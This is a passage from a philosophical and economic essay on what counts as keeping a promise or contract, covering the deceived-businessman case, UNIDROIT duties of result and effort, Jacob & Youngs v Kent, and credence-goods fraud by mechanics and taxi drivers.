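Philosophers who study well-being have a parallel dispute about whether a desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about or when the person feels satisfied. Parfit (1984) compares two theories in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. *Preference-Hedonism* counts only a person's preferences about features of their life that they can detect by introspection, while the *Success Theory* counts all their preferences about their own life. If you strongly want other people not to deceive you, and they deceive you so well that you never notice, your life is worse according to the Success Theory but not according to Preference-Hedonism.

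In a well-known example from Shelly Kagan's 1998 book *Normative Ethics*, as retold by Weijers (2017), two businessmen die believing that their lives went just as they had hoped. Each thought his wife and children loved him, his firm was doing well and his neighbours respected him. One of them was right, but the other's wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had stolen so much that the business was about to go bankrupt. The two lives felt exactly the same from the inside, yet most people say they would prefer the first, which suggests that how well a life goes depends on more than how it feels.

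Weijers argues in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* (2017) that two structural problems with the thought experiment stop it from being reliable evidence about well-being. The case is hard to imagine as described. In real life, a man tends to notice if his wife, children and business partner all despise him, and bankruptcy is difficult to hide. Readers may say they prefer the honest life because they can't help imagining him finding out. A hedonist can add that it is sensible to dislike being deceived, since deception usually ends in misery, and that this dislike persists even when a philosopher stipulates that the deception won't end that way.

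The emigrant's case avoids some of this, because little could have come to light and nothing practical depended on it. If somebody had told him the truth at eighty-nine, he would have been upset that there had been no flowers for all those years. The hedonist can reply that the emigrant would have been worse off only from that moment, and that it was kinder not to tell him. But he would have been upset about the missing flowers, not about his own comfort, which had been real. He had asked for flowers because he cared about the grave, and his comfort came from thinking that somebody was looking after it.

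Fehige and Wessels argue in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It* that false beliefs can be part of a harm, not merely a cause of it. People often want, for its own sake, not to have false beliefs. If having our desires fulfilled is at least part of our welfare, and we have some duty to promote other people's welfare or avoid harming them, then causing a false belief is often directly wrong. On this view, the cousin's letters did him a further harm rather than a kindness that made up for the missing flowers.

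Still, whether she broke her promise does not depend on which theory of well-being is right. Parfit describes meeting a stranger who is thought to be dying and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again and, unknown to Parfit, the stranger is cured. Parfit finds it implausible that this makes his own life go better, which is why the Success Theory is limited to desires about one's own life. Suppose the emigrant had met such a stranger on the boat, and his cousin had promised to visit the man in hospital. She never goes, she never mentions it, and the emigrant never asks. Even on the Success Theory, the stranger's lonely month in hospital may not have made the emigrant's life any worse, but she has still broken her word to the emigrant. Thomson makes a similar point about trespass. If I pinch your nose while you are in a coma, I may do you no harm and you may never find out, but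 you had a claim that I not do it.

A hedonist about well-being can therefore agree that contractors owe the deed. But the dispute over well-being does affect how much an undiscovered breach matters. Thomson holds that the strictness of a claim depends on how much worse off the claimholder would be if it were infringed, leaving out any distress caused by what they come to believe. So a breach is no less serious because the client is spared the distress of discovering it. But if the breach makes the client no worse off in any other way, the claim has no strictness. Her example is someone who swears to you over the phone to eat their spinach, when you don't care whether they do. You have a claim that they eat it, but it is permissible for them not to.

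Thomson thinks things can be very bad for people who never hear about them, so she would not put the flowers in the same class as the spinach. A hedonist who accepted the rest of her theory would have to. On the hedonist's view, the cousin broke her promise every spring, but a reason as slight as rain would have justified staying at home.

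## Whether effort, result or purpose sets the standard

The cousin had promised the emigrant flowers on his mother's grave every spring. Suppose she had set out with tulips each April but had sometimes found the cemetery locked. Or suppose she had planted a rose bush by the headstone, and it had flowered every June without her. What the emigrant believed doesn't settle whether she kept her promise, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which of them matter. In the first case she tried, and in the second she provided something arguably as good, but in neither did she do quite what she said she would.

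### Effort and result

Singh describes a paramedic nurse treating a patient who has collapsed with apparent heart failure, for which the standard procedure is a shot of nitrates. If the nurse gives the right amount and the patient dies anyway, or survives with complications that the nurse inadvertently caused, the nurse has still done the right thing. Singh would expect more of an emergency physician or a cardiologist, who should consider further information and risks before choosing a treatment.

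Singh explains this by saying that when nobody can guarantee the right outcome, an organisation adopts a procedure and in effect defines whatever results from it as correct. But it is odd to call a patient's death a correct outcome. It is simpler to say that the nurse undertook to give the treatment, not to save the patient, so the goal condition was an action and he performed it. Whether he fulfilled the commitment still depends on what he did, so a nurse who gave half the dose would have failed even if the patient had recovered.

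The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, draw a similar distinction. Article 5.1.4, reproduced in Unilex's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)*, separates a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts. A contractor with a duty of result has failed to perform if the result is not achieved, unless an event beyond the contractor's control excuses the failure. A contractor with a duty of best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances.

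In the official examples, one distributor promises to sell 15,000 items in a year but sells only 13,000, so it has broken its promise however hard it worked. Another promises to use its best efforts to expand sales. It has no quota, but it must advertise, visit customers and provide proper service, as a reasonable distributor would. If it never visits anybody, it has probably broken its promise, even if it sincerely thinks it did its best. Its sales figures are evidence of its effort but don't settle the question, since a good distributor can have a bad year.

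One job can involve both duties. According to the comments, a firm that repairs a machine may owe best efforts on the overall quality of the repair but a result on the replacement of certain parts. The mechanic in the garage must therefore fit new brake pads. If the owner had also asked the mechanic to fix an intermittent rattle, the mechanic would probably owe only a competent search for the cause.

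The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts (2016) list four factors, in article 5.1.5, for deciding whether an unclear contract requires a result or only an effort. The first is the wording. A builder who writes that the work "will be completed before 31 December" promises a result, while one who undertakes "to try" promises an effort. The second is the price and the other terms, since an unusually high price or a penalty for failure suggests that the contractor has guaranteed the result. The third is the normal degree of risk. A space agency whose past launches have failed 22% of the time can't be expected to guarantee that a satellite will reach orbit, but a merchant who promises 20 tons of steel on 30 June has to deliver it. The fourth is the client's influence over the outcome. A firm that trains a client's engineers to use a new chemical process can't promise that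 they will master it, because they may not pay attention.

These factors can conflict, for example if the space agency writes that it "will" put the satellite into orbit. Article 5.1.5 does not rank them, but the parties can apply them before work starts because they concern the bargain and the kind of work involved. None of them depends on whether the client ultimately thinks the contractor succeeded.

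### The red jacket and the yellow coat

Even when the contractor clearly owes a result, the words of the promise may describe it badly. In *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind imagine that Joel wants to spot his friend Eve in the crowd at a rally, and she promises to wear her red jacket. She later decides she would rather wear her yellow coat, which is just as easy to see. Riedener and Schwind think she may wear the coat, as long as she tells Joel in time.

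On their account, a promise has a *point*, which is a reason, independent of the promise, to do the promised thing for the other person's sake. The speaker communicates this reason, often without stating it, and the promise strengthens it and protects it against competing reasons. The speaker must then do something "close enough" to what they said, either by doing the promised thing in a way that the point favours or by doing something else that the point determinately favours at least as much. The first option rules out leaving the pub at 8.01 after promising to be there at eight so that two friends can have a drink together, while the second permits the yellow coat.

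Joel will be looking for red, so until he knows about the change, Eve's yellow coat doesn't help him find her as the jacket would have. If she sends him a message but his phone has no signal, she hasn't given him an equivalent, though she may not be to blame. Joel's belief about what she is wearing therefore matters, but only because the purpose was for him to find her. It makes no difference whether he believes she has kept her promise.

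Because of the word "determinately", the second option doesn't allow just any useful substitute. Alice promises to meet Brandon at the pub because he has had a bad week. A box of Led Zeppelin records might improve his week just as much, but she can't send him one instead. An evening of company and whiskey is so different from an evening alone with music that Brandon could reasonably prefer either. Joel, by contrast, has no reason to prefer red to yellow if all he wants is to spot her.

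A commitment can also lose its purpose. Leo promises Karen his wooden model of HMS Beagle for her collection. She then loses all interest in model ships and sells the collection, but says she still wants the Beagle for kindling. Riedener and Schwind think Leo no longer has to give it to her. He hasn't fulfilled the promise, since Karen never got the ship, but the commitment has ended. This is convincing for a gift. If Karen had bought the ship, Leo could hardly keep it because she had lost interest in ships. The purpose of a sale must therefore be wider than the buyer's original reason for wanting the item.

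In other cases, a person can still serve a promise's purpose after failing to keep its exact terms. Norah promises to return Oscar's book in person by Saturday because he wants it back. If Helen steals the book from Norah on Friday and gives it to Oscar, Norah has nothing left to do. If Helen instead keeps the book until Sunday and then gives it back to Norah, Norah has missed the deadline but must still return the book.

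Contractors might find it convenient to decide for themselves that a purpose has lapsed. Riedener and Schwind discuss Rose, who promised to help baptise Sam's daughter for the good of the child's soul, and has since become an atheist. They think she still owes Sam her help if he could reasonably go on believing in baptism after hearing her arguments. The test is what the client *would* reasonably believe about the purpose, given the contractor's relevant evidence. Although this test depends on the client's perspective, it doesn't excuse the lying mechanic, because an owner who had the mechanic's evidence, including the old pads, would still want new ones.

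The case for holding Eve to her words is that Joel asked for red, or at least accepted it, and it is not obvious that she should decide what will do instead. Suppose he replies to her message that he would still like her to wear the jacket. If its only purpose was to help him spot her, Riedener and Schwind's account seems to let her wear the coat anyway. On Owens's view, the promise gave Joel the authority to insist. Owens accepts that breaking a promise can wrong somebody even if there was no other reason to do what was promised. Riedener and Schwind test this with the case of Yuri, who promises Zora that he will count the blades of grass in his garden when both know that it would be pointless. They argue that Yuri has not made a promise at all, because promising involves presenting oneself as having a reason to do the thing for the other person's sake.

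They may be right about the grass, but most clients' whims are not like that. Riedener and Schwind accept that other people's harmless desires, even silly ones, give us reasons to act. If Joel had said at the start that he simply liked the red jacket, that would have been part of the point. So the disagreement is mainly about preferences the client did not mention at the time of the promise.

### The wrong brand of pipe

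In *Jacob & Youngs, Inc. v Kent*, Cardozo (1921) had to decide what follows when a builder substitutes one product for another by mistake. Jacob & Youngs had built a country house for George Kent for more than $77,000. The specifications called for wrought-iron pipe made in Reading, but after living in the house for about nine months, Kent learned that some of the pipe came from other factories. Pipe made in Cohoes, for example, differed from Reading pipe only in the maker's name, which appeared every six or seven feet. Kent's architect had inspected the pipe when it arrived and did not notice the difference.

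The architect told the builder to redo the plumbing, which would have meant demolishing large parts of the house because most of the pipe was now inside the walls. The builder refused and sued for the unpaid balance of $3,483.46. The trial judge would not hear evidence that the other pipe was just as good, and directed a verdict for Kent. New York's highest court ruled for the builder, four to three.

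Cardozo, writing for the majority, said that courts never hold that a contractor "fills the measure of his duty by less than full performance". But when a defect is trivial and innocent, the contractor may be able to pay damages for it instead of forfeiting the price. Lawyers call this *substantial performance*. To decide whether it applies, a court weighs the purpose of the work and the client's wishes against the contractor's excuse and the harshness of insisting on the exact terms. A builder who departs from the contract on purpose cannot rely on this doctrine, and has no general right to install whatever it thinks is "just as good". Cardozo also thought that a substitution might matter more in art than in something merely useful, much as courts treat portraits and factory walls differently when a contract requires the client's satisfaction.

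Replacing the pipe would have cost so much that damages on that basis could have made the builder's victory worthless. Cardozo held that Kent could claim only the difference in value between the house he got and the house he ordered, which was little or nothing. He compared the case to one in which a subcontractor mistakenly builds part of a foundation with New Hampshire granite instead of Vermont granite of the same quality. The usual measure of damages is the cost of replacement, but not when that cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

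Kent asked for another hearing because the contract also required the builder to replace defective work. The Court of Appeals of New York refused in *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921). It explained that the promise to replace the pipe, like the promise to install it, remained in force, but the law limited the remedy to damages.

Judge McLaughlin, dissenting, argued that the wording of the contract sets the standard. Of the 2,000 feet or more of pipe in the house, at most 1,000 came from Reading. The plumbers had checked the first delivery and then ordered the rest without naming a maker, which he considered as bad as deliberately using the wrong pipe. In his view, Kent had a right to the pipe he had contracted for, even if his reason was a "mere whim". McLaughlin quoted an earlier judgment that if an owner orders a plain Doric column, the builder may not put up a Corinthian one,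 even though it is more elegant and costs more.

McLaughlin seems right about what the builder owed, and Cardozo largely agreed with him. They disagreed about whether the builder should lose about 4.5% of the price for using a different brand of pipe. The decision doesn't support a looser standard of fulfilment, because the builder can be paid without having fulfilled the commitment. Riedener and Schwind's test might go further and count installing the equivalent pipe as keeping the promise, if Kent had communicated only a wish for sound plumbing. But Eve told Joel about the coat while he could still object, whereas nobody told Kent about the pipe until it was behind his walls.

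American sales law is stricter about goods. A buyer can generally reject goods that differ from the contract in any respect, though the seller can sometimes correct a faulty delivery. If Kent had ordered Reading pipe from a merchant and received Cohoes pipe, he could have rejected it. Cardozo's explanation is that a seller can take back defective goods, whereas a builder can't recover labour that has become part of somebody's house. The pipe fails to match the order in both cases, but the builder would lose more if the buyer insisted on a match.

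### Putting a number on partial fulfilment

Simari, Broecheler and colleagues, in *Promises Kept, Promises Broken*, score promises on a scale from 0 to 1, in order to predict how reliable a contractor will be. They start from what a particular client regards as an acceptable replacement. A shop may not mind getting green balls instead of blue ones, for example, as long as the number is right. Write δ(a, b) for the distance, from the client's point of view, between a promised action a and an action b. Write φ for the distance between the promise and what the contractor did, taking time into account. The distances must satisfy six axioms:

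- **A1.** δ(a, b) = 0 exactly when b can replace a for this client.
- **A2.** If c differs from a in all the ways that b does and in others too, and the extra differences matter to the client, then δ(a, b) < δ(a, c).
- **A3.** If c can replace b, then δ(a, b) = δ(a, c).
- **F1.** φ is never smaller than δ, so good timing cannot make up for doing the wrong thing.
- **F2.** If the contractor does nothing, φ is infinite.
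- **F3.** If the contractor acts at the agreed time, φ = δ.

The axioms do not specify whether early or late performance counts as fulfilment, because clients differ. For example, a grocer with a full fridge does not want fish delivered three days early.

To score a promise, one divides it into parts, matches each part with something the contractor did, and calculates

degree of fulfilment = e^(−Σ ωᵢφᵢ),

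where ωᵢ is the share of the promise that part i represents. Suppose a supplier promises ten blue balls on a certain day, and the distance for each part is the number of balls missing plus the number of days early or late.

| What the supplier delivers | Σ ωᵢφᵢ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seven and three, all on the day | 0 | 1 |
| Seven on the day, three a day late | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.74 |
| Seven on the day, two a day late, one two days late | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.67 |
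| Five of the seven and all of the three, on the day | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | 0.25 |
| All ten, three days early | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.05 |
| Seven on the day, three never | 0.3 × ∞ | 0 |

Simari and colleagues expect most readers to accept the order of the first three scores. The fifth score is absurd for a shop with plenty of storage, which should choose a different scale for early deliveries.

The score also depends on how the promise is divided. Suppose the supplier delivers eight balls on the day in a single consignment. Comparing eight with ten directly gives a distance of 2 and a score of 0.14. Dividing the ten into seven and three, and the eight into five and three, gives a score of 0.25, as in the fourth row. Dividing the ten into eight and two, with nothing to match the two, gives a score of 0. To avoid this ambiguity, Simari and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on the matching when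 each delivery is made, or that the contractor state which promise the delivery is for.

The axioms also don't handle tolerances well. In an example from the same paper, a client orders 5 mm screws and allows an error of 0.3 mm. Screws of 5.2 mm can then replace 5 mm ones, and 5.4 mm screws can replace 5.2 mm ones, but 5.4 mm screws are too big to replace 5 mm ones. Axiom A3 doesn't allow this combination. If 5.4 mm screws can replace 5.2 mm ones, it requires both to be equally far from 5 mm, and since the 5.2 mm screws are at distance zero, the 5.4 mm screws must be too. A client who accepts small departures needs to measure each one from the original promise, not from the last acceptable substitute.

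Simari and colleagues applied their method to records of more than 117 million American flights. A flight that arrives 18 minutes late scores about 0.82 on one scale and about 0.45 on a harsher one. One airline's record worsened over the years if the promise was to arrive on time, but improved if the promise was to depart on time. The scales reflect what different passengers care about, not what they believe happened, so a passenger who sleeps through a late landing and thinks the plane was punctual does not raise the score. But the axioms let a passenger choose the harsher scale after landing, so the scale can serve as a fair standard only if the parties settle it beforehand. A score of 0.82 also doesn't show whether the airline kept its promise. An airline that promised to land at 8.15 and landed at 8.33 broke its promise, even if most passengers would fly with it again.

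### Agreeing on what was promised

In the pipe case, if Kent and the builder had both understood "Reading" as a way of specifying quality, Cohoes pipe of the same quality would have met the specification in full. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a judge looks first for the parties' common intention and, if there was none, for the meaning that reasonable people of the same kind would have given the words. Article 4.3 lists evidence for this, including the negotiations, the purpose of the contract and what the parties did afterwards. In an example that Unilex reproduces, a contract calls for a book of "about 300 pages" and the author submits 500. The extra length need not be a breach, because the publisher wanted the figure for administrative reasons and had told the author that it was fine to exceed it substantially.

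The client's purposes help to determine the goal condition in the same way. If the owner tells the mechanic that the car will be towing a caravan over the mountains, that helps to determine which brake pads are "the right type". If the mechanic then fits pads meant for light use in town, they are the wrong type, even if the owner believes they are suited to the mountains.

The client's later conduct is trickier evidence, because it can seem as though the client's acceptance sets the standard. In another of the examples, a supplier agrees to provide a shopping mall with "salt" for clearing ice over five years. For two winters it supplies a substance that melts ice but isn't a salt, and the mall does not object. When the mall complains at the start of the third winter, its earlier silence supports the inference that both parties had meant "salt" to include the substance. The official comments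 treat such conduct as evidence of the original agreement, and as a rule it can explain the terms but not contradict them. The inference also seems to assume that the mall knew what it was spreading. If the supplier had labelled the sacks "rock salt", the mall's silence might show only that it believed the label.

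## How false and unverified reports exploit the client's belief

If the mall pays for whatever it believes to be rock salt, the supplier can earn the money by supplying salt or by just printing "rock salt" on a sack, which costs almost nothing. Any contractor whose reward depends on the client's belief has the same choice. Doing the work usually convinces the client that it was done, but other methods can too, often with less effort.

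### From the report to the fact

An owner who hears "the new pads are in" and concludes that they are is making two assumptions about the mechanic. Falcone and Firozabadi (1999), in *The challenge of trust*, describe a way of separating them, which a researcher called Demolombe presented at a workshop on deception among software agents. A contractor is *sincere* if they believe what they tell the client, and *credible* if what they believe is true. Write I(p) for "the contractor tells the client that p" and B(p) for "the contractor believes that p". The owner then reasons

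I(p) → B(p) → p.

The first step depends on the mechanic being sincere, and the second on the mechanic being credible. The owner ends up equally wrong about the pads whether the mechanic is lying or muddled.

Owners also assume that if the mechanic mentions no problem, there was none. This inference requires two further properties from Demolombe's list. The mechanic must be *vigilant*, so that if there is a problem r, the mechanic believes there is, and *co-operative*, so that the mechanic tells the owner what they believe. Then r → B(r) → I(r), and if the owner hears nothing, r is false. A mechanic can make this inference unreliable by noticing a problem and keeping quiet, or by taking care not to notice one.

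The simplest way to exploit the owner's reasoning is a false report, but a mechanic can also do it with true statements. "Your new pads came this morning, I've had the front wheels off, and the car's ready to collect" can be true in every part while the new pads are still in their box. Falcone and Firozabadi report a definition of deceit, from work by Firozabadi and Jones, that covers this case. The deceiver does not believe p, sends a message m, and expects the other person to treat m as sufficient evidence for p. The definition doesn't require m to be false. The deceiver also doesn't have to believe that p is false, so a mechanic who has no idea whether the job is finished, and says yes to end the call, is deceiving the owner too.

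The mechanic could hide evidence that the owner might otherwise find later, for example by unplugging the sensor that lights a warning lamp when the brake pads wear thin. *The challenge of trust* also describes work by Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis, who distinguish a lie from a *bluff*, in which the deceiver misleads by behaviour, such as leaving an empty brake-pad box on the passenger seat. They call deception *passive* when the deceiver merely lets someone keep a false belief.

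A contractor can also lower the client's expectations. If the mechanic says new pads always grind for the first few months, an owner who hears worn-out pads grinding will think nothing is wrong. With a vaguer job, such as fixing a rattle, the mechanic might say nobody could do better with a car of this age. The owner may then know exactly what the mechanic did and be wrong only about what was possible.

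A client can also believe a false report that was made honestly. For example, a mechanic might fit brake pads to the wrong silver hatchback and report the job done, without anyone checking. Heavier penalties for lying would not help the owner in such a case.

### When faking pays

Suppose a brake job pays the mechanic w. Honest work costs c in parts and labour, while faking it costs d, for a phone call and an invoice. The owner catches a fake with probability q, in which case the mechanic loses the pay and also suffers a penalty F, such as a fine. An honest mechanic earns w − c. A mechanic who fakes the job earns, on average,

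(1 − q)w − qF − d.

This is more than w − c when

c − d > q(w + F).

The left side is what the mechanic saves by skipping the work, and the right side is what the mechanic can expect to lose by faking it. Let w = $300, c = $200, d = $10 and F = $500. Faking saves $190 and puts $800 at risk, so it pays whenever q is below 190/800, or about 0.24. An honest mechanic makes $100. A mechanic who fakes the job makes $210 on average if owners catch one fake in ten, and $50 if they catch three in ten.

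| Penalty F | Faking pays if owners catch fewer than |
|---|---|
| $0 | 63% of fakes |
| $500 | 24% |
| $1,500 | 11% |
| $3,500 | 5% |

Losing the pay is a weak deterrent by itself, since owners would have to catch nearly two fakes in three. A heavy penalty can compensate for rare checks, but if q is zero, the right side is zero whatever the penalty. Raising w to $500 lowers the threshold to 19%, because a dishonest mechanic has more to lose, but higher pay doesn't deter faking either if nobody ever checks.

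Owners who wrongly accuse honest mechanics can also encourage faking. Suppose they do this with probability r, perhaps because new pads squeal, and the accused mechanic suffers the same losses as one caught faking. Faking then pays when c − d > (q − r)(w + F), so accusations don't deter it if owners accuse honest and dishonest mechanics equally often. If r is 0.1, owners have to catch about 34% of fakes instead of 24% to deter faking.

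It isn't sensible for owners to check every job. Suppose an inspection costs $50, always exposes a fake, and saves the owner the $300 when it does. It is then worth paying for only if more than one job in six is a fake. An owner who also counts the danger of worn brakes will check even when fakes are somewhat rarer, but if nearly all mechanics are honest, hardly any owners will check, and faking becomes profitable again. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe a similar result by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky about experts who can skimp on a diagnosis. If every expert were careful, customers would have no reason to pay for a second opinion, but without second opinions, experts would have no reason to be careful.

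The penalty F also presupposes the objective criterion. An owner needs a ground for imposing it, which is that the contractor did not do what they had agreed to do. A buyer needs the same kind of ground to revoke an acceptance.

### What a bare report is worth

Suppose mechanics finish 80 out of every 100 brake jobs. They report "done" for all 80, and also for 16 of the 20 they haven't finished. Owners therefore receive 96 reports, of which 80 are true. By Bayes' rule,

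P(finished | report) = (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.83.

After the phone call, an owner can be about 83% confident that the job is done, up from 80% before it. Yet many owners would feel that the call had settled the question.

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often mechanics report "done" after finishing a job than after not finishing it. Here the ratio is 1 to 0.8, or 1.25, which raises the odds from 4:1 to 5:1. If mechanics made the false report for only one unfinished job in ten, the ratio would be 10, the odds would be 40:1, and the owner could be almost 98% confident on hearing the same words. If they always reported "done", the call would be no evidence that the job was finished. Ringing back to ask "Are you sure?" wouldn't help much, since a mechanic who lied or was mistaken the first time will probably give the same answer again.

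An admission of failure is much better evidence. In this example, the four owners whose mechanics admit the job isn't finished can be certain of it, because nobody reports a finished job as unfinished.

If owners believe whatever their mechanics tell them, 96 of the 100 commitments count as fulfilled under the belief criterion. Without fitting any more brake pads, a garage could raise that number to 100 by teaching its mechanics never to admit failure.

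The share of false reports also depends on what a mechanic gains by making one. If owners start paying as soon as the mechanic phones, without checking the work, q falls and more mechanics find it worthwhile to fake the job. The reports become weaker evidence as owners rely on them more. Honest mechanics suffer too, because owners who cannot tell honest reports from false ones have no reason to give the honest ones more weight.

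### Buyers who cannot tell afterwards

Economists call a good or service a *credence good* if its buyers have to take the seller's word for what they need. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. People find out how good a bottle of wine is by drinking it, but they may never find out whether their car needed a repair they paid for.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three ways of cheating such a buyer. Suppose a car's cooler leaks and needs either a cheap gasket or complete replacement. In *undertreatment*, the mechanic fits a gasket when the car needs a new cooler. In *overtreatment*, the mechanic fits a new cooler when a gasket would have been enough. In *overcharging*, the mechanic fits a gasket and bills for a new cooler.

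Overcharging in this way is a clear case of undetected non-performance, because the customer believes the car has a new cooler when it doesn't. In overtreatment, the customer does get a new cooler and is wrong only about having needed it. A mechanic who undertook to replace the cooler has then fulfilled the commitment, although the customer agreed to the job only because of the false diagnosis.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the form of cheating depends on what the customer can check. Suppose the customer can tell whether the car works but not what the mechanic did to it. A dishonest mechanic will do a cheap repair and bill for an expensive one, such as a new cooler, because fitting an unnecessary cooler would add to the costs without adding to the bill. If the customer asks for the old parts back, the mechanic can no longer bill for a cooler that wasn't fitted, but may now find it profitable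 to fit one that the car doesn't need.

Under certain conditions, prices can remove the incentive to cheat. If the garage has to provide a repair that works, but customers can't see which repair it did, it can charge the same price for either repair and gain nothing by lying. If customers can see the repair, but the garage isn't liable for choosing one too cheap to fix the problem, it can make the same profit on each. For example, it might sell a gasket that costs it $40 for $90 and a cooler that costs it $240 for $290, making $50 either way. These results also assume that customers have the same needs and value a repair equally, and that both sides are committed to the repair once the garage has made its diagnosis.

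Cheating is hard to measure in real garages, because a mechanic who replaces a sound part may be incompetent or cautious. These explanations are much less plausible for a taxi driver who takes a long detour. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) therefore tested drivers in Athens. Undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes, carrying hidden GPS devices to record the route. In groups of three, they took separate taxis a minute or two apart from the same starting point to the same destination. One passenger named the destination in Greek. Another also spoke Greek, but said he didn't know the city and asked whether the driver knew the place. The third said the same in English.

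Drivers took passengers who said they didn't know the city on detours about twice as long as those for apparent locals. They overcharged about 22% of the English speakers, with bogus surcharges or the wrong tariff, but only about 6% of the Greek speakers. Fares are the same all over Greece, so a Greek from another town would probably know the rules but a foreigner might not. Drivers cheated more when the passenger seemed less able to notice, as one would expect if they were responding to q. Passengers who looked rich did not suffer significantly more fraud, which counts against the idea that drivers simply charged what they thought people could afford. Most drivers were honest, and a researcher who checked only whether passengers reached their destinations would have missed the fraud.

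In a second experiment, described in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market* (2013), Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter had all the passengers say they didn't know Athens and ask for a receipt. Half of them added that their employer would reimburse the fare. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that, in the published results, drivers overcharged 37% of these passengers and 20% of the others. The researchers explain the difference by arguing that someone who isn't paying is less likely to notice or report a false fare. Drivers may also feel less guilty about taking money from a company, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

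Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, took computers with a fault they had introduced to repair shops in Germany. The repair needed no new parts, and 98% of the repairs succeeded. In the first part of the experiment, some customers mentioned a diagnosis they had found online. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, describing an earlier version of the study, report that customers with a correct diagnosis paid about the same as those who offered none, while those with a wrong diagnosis paid twice as much. The shops may have been billing for the repair the customer seemed to expect, and so exploiting a false belief they had not created. In a related Austrian experiment, shops charged about €70 on average, but over 80% more when told that an insurer would pay. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and inflated working hours.

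Nearly all these customers got a working computer, just as the taxi passengers reached their destinations. The experiments are therefore good evidence that contractors cheat where clients cannot check, but they are more about inflated bills than about work that nobody did. Skipped work is harder to study because someone has to know the car's condition beforehand and take the car apart afterwards, as the Californian investigators did with the brake-repair chain.

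### Setbacks that may not have happened

During a long project, the contractor can influence what the client expects. In *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns*, Feng, Taylor and colleagues (2022) model a client who pays the running costs of such a project, for example a piece of software. The client can check whether the finished software works, but can't observe progress. Genuine setbacks occur at random, and each one forces the contractor to start again. The contractor finishes after working for a fixed period, X̄, without a setback.

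A contractor can exploit the client's belief by spending a month's money on something else and inventing a setback to explain the delay. Or, when a real setback occurs, the contractor can stop work, keep taking the money, and report the setback a month later as if it had just happened.

These excuses are plausible because honest projects also run late. Suppose a project takes ten weeks of uninterrupted work, and setbacks that force the contractor to start over occur once every 20 weeks on average. The chance of finishing in ten weeks without a setback is e^(−10/20), or about 61%. The average honest project then takes about 13 weeks, and roughly one in eleven takes more than 20. A client still waiting in week 20 may therefore have either an unlucky contractor or a dishonest one.

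A strict deadline does not solve the problem. If the deadline is week 15 and a setback occurs in week 12, the contractor can't finish in time and might as well do nothing for three weeks at the client's expense. But if the client grants an extension after every setback, the contractor can go on reporting setbacks forever.

In Feng and colleagues' best contract, the client sets a soft deadline and pays a reward on delivery that is larger the earlier the contractor finishes. If the contractor reports a setback when less than X̄ of the time remains, the client chooses at random between cancelling the project without a reward and extending the deadline so that X̄ remains. The terms must make the contractor at least as well off reporting a real setback immediately as hiding it for a while. Feng and colleagues prove that the best contract makes the contractor equally well off either way, and that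 it gives the contractor no reason to invent setbacks.

Keeping the contractor honest means that the client will sometimes cancel a project that an honest contractor would have finished, and that other projects will run far over schedule. Feng and colleagues mention the FBI's case-file software, which the bureau cancelled in 2005 after spending $170 million. They argue that such failures need not be due to incompetence, because even the best contract will produce some.

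In this model, the reward depends on working software, so the contractor gains nothing by falsely reporting that the work is finished. The contractor can still gain by lying about why the software is late. An objective test of completion protects the client only against false beliefs about completion.

### What holds contractors back

A contractor with a reputation to protect has more to lose. If a mechanic caught faking the brake job also loses five future jobs, each worth $100 in profit, F rises by $500 and the threshold falls from 24% to about 15%. But he loses those jobs, like the money for a fine, only if someone finds out.

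The evidence for reputation's effect is mixed. In a field experiment by Schneider, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, an undercover customer told some garages that he was new in town and looking for a reliable mechanic, and told others that he was about to move away. The prospect of future business made no detectable difference to the repairs, but it lowered the average diagnosis fee, which any customer can see, by about 37%. Rasch and Waibel found that garages with less concern for their reputation cheated more often, but only six of their 124 garages overcharged at all. Online ratings look more promising. Kerschbamer and colleagues found that ratings helped customers find computer shops that did good work at reasonable prices, especially on sites that filter out untrustworthy reviews. This is a little surprising, because customers can judge friendliness and speed much better than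 the repair.

Liability worked much better in a laboratory experiment that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) report in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. They had 936 participants play buyers and sellers under sixteen combinations of rules. Buyers needed either a cheap or an expensive service, and only the sellers knew which. Making sellers liable for providing an adequate service greatly improved the results, but letting buyers see which service they had received made little difference. Competition lowered prices but did not protect buyers. When sellers were not liable and buyers could not see which service they had received, competition increased the rate of undertreatment from 53% to 73%.

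However, liability in this experiment prevented sellers from choosing an inadequate service, so no buyer had to discover the failure or prove it to a court. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that a real car may leave the garage in working order and develop the same symptoms weeks later. A longer warranty would cover that, but the car might also break down for unrelated reasons, or the owner might drive it carelessly. And if the old brake pads still stop the car, the owner has no reason to make a claim.

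Some contractors are honest. Let h be the amount that would just compensate a mechanic for the discomfort of cheating. Faking is then worthwhile only when c − d − h > q(w + F). A mechanic whose h is more than $190 will fit the pads even if there is no chance of getting caught, when no fine or bad review could deter cheating. The laboratory results suggest that such people matter, because even without liability or any way to see the service, the market worked considerably better than it would have if all the sellers had been purely selfish. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also describe an experiment in which sellers who had made a non-binding promise to the buyer cheated less. In *Please be Honest and Provide Evidence*, Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2016) asked 96 people to submit a theft claim to an imaginary insurer. Those who first read out a statement that they would be truthful lied less, while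 asking people for evidence of owning the stolen items made no difference. The study was small and the claims were pretend, but it suggests that h is not completely fixed.

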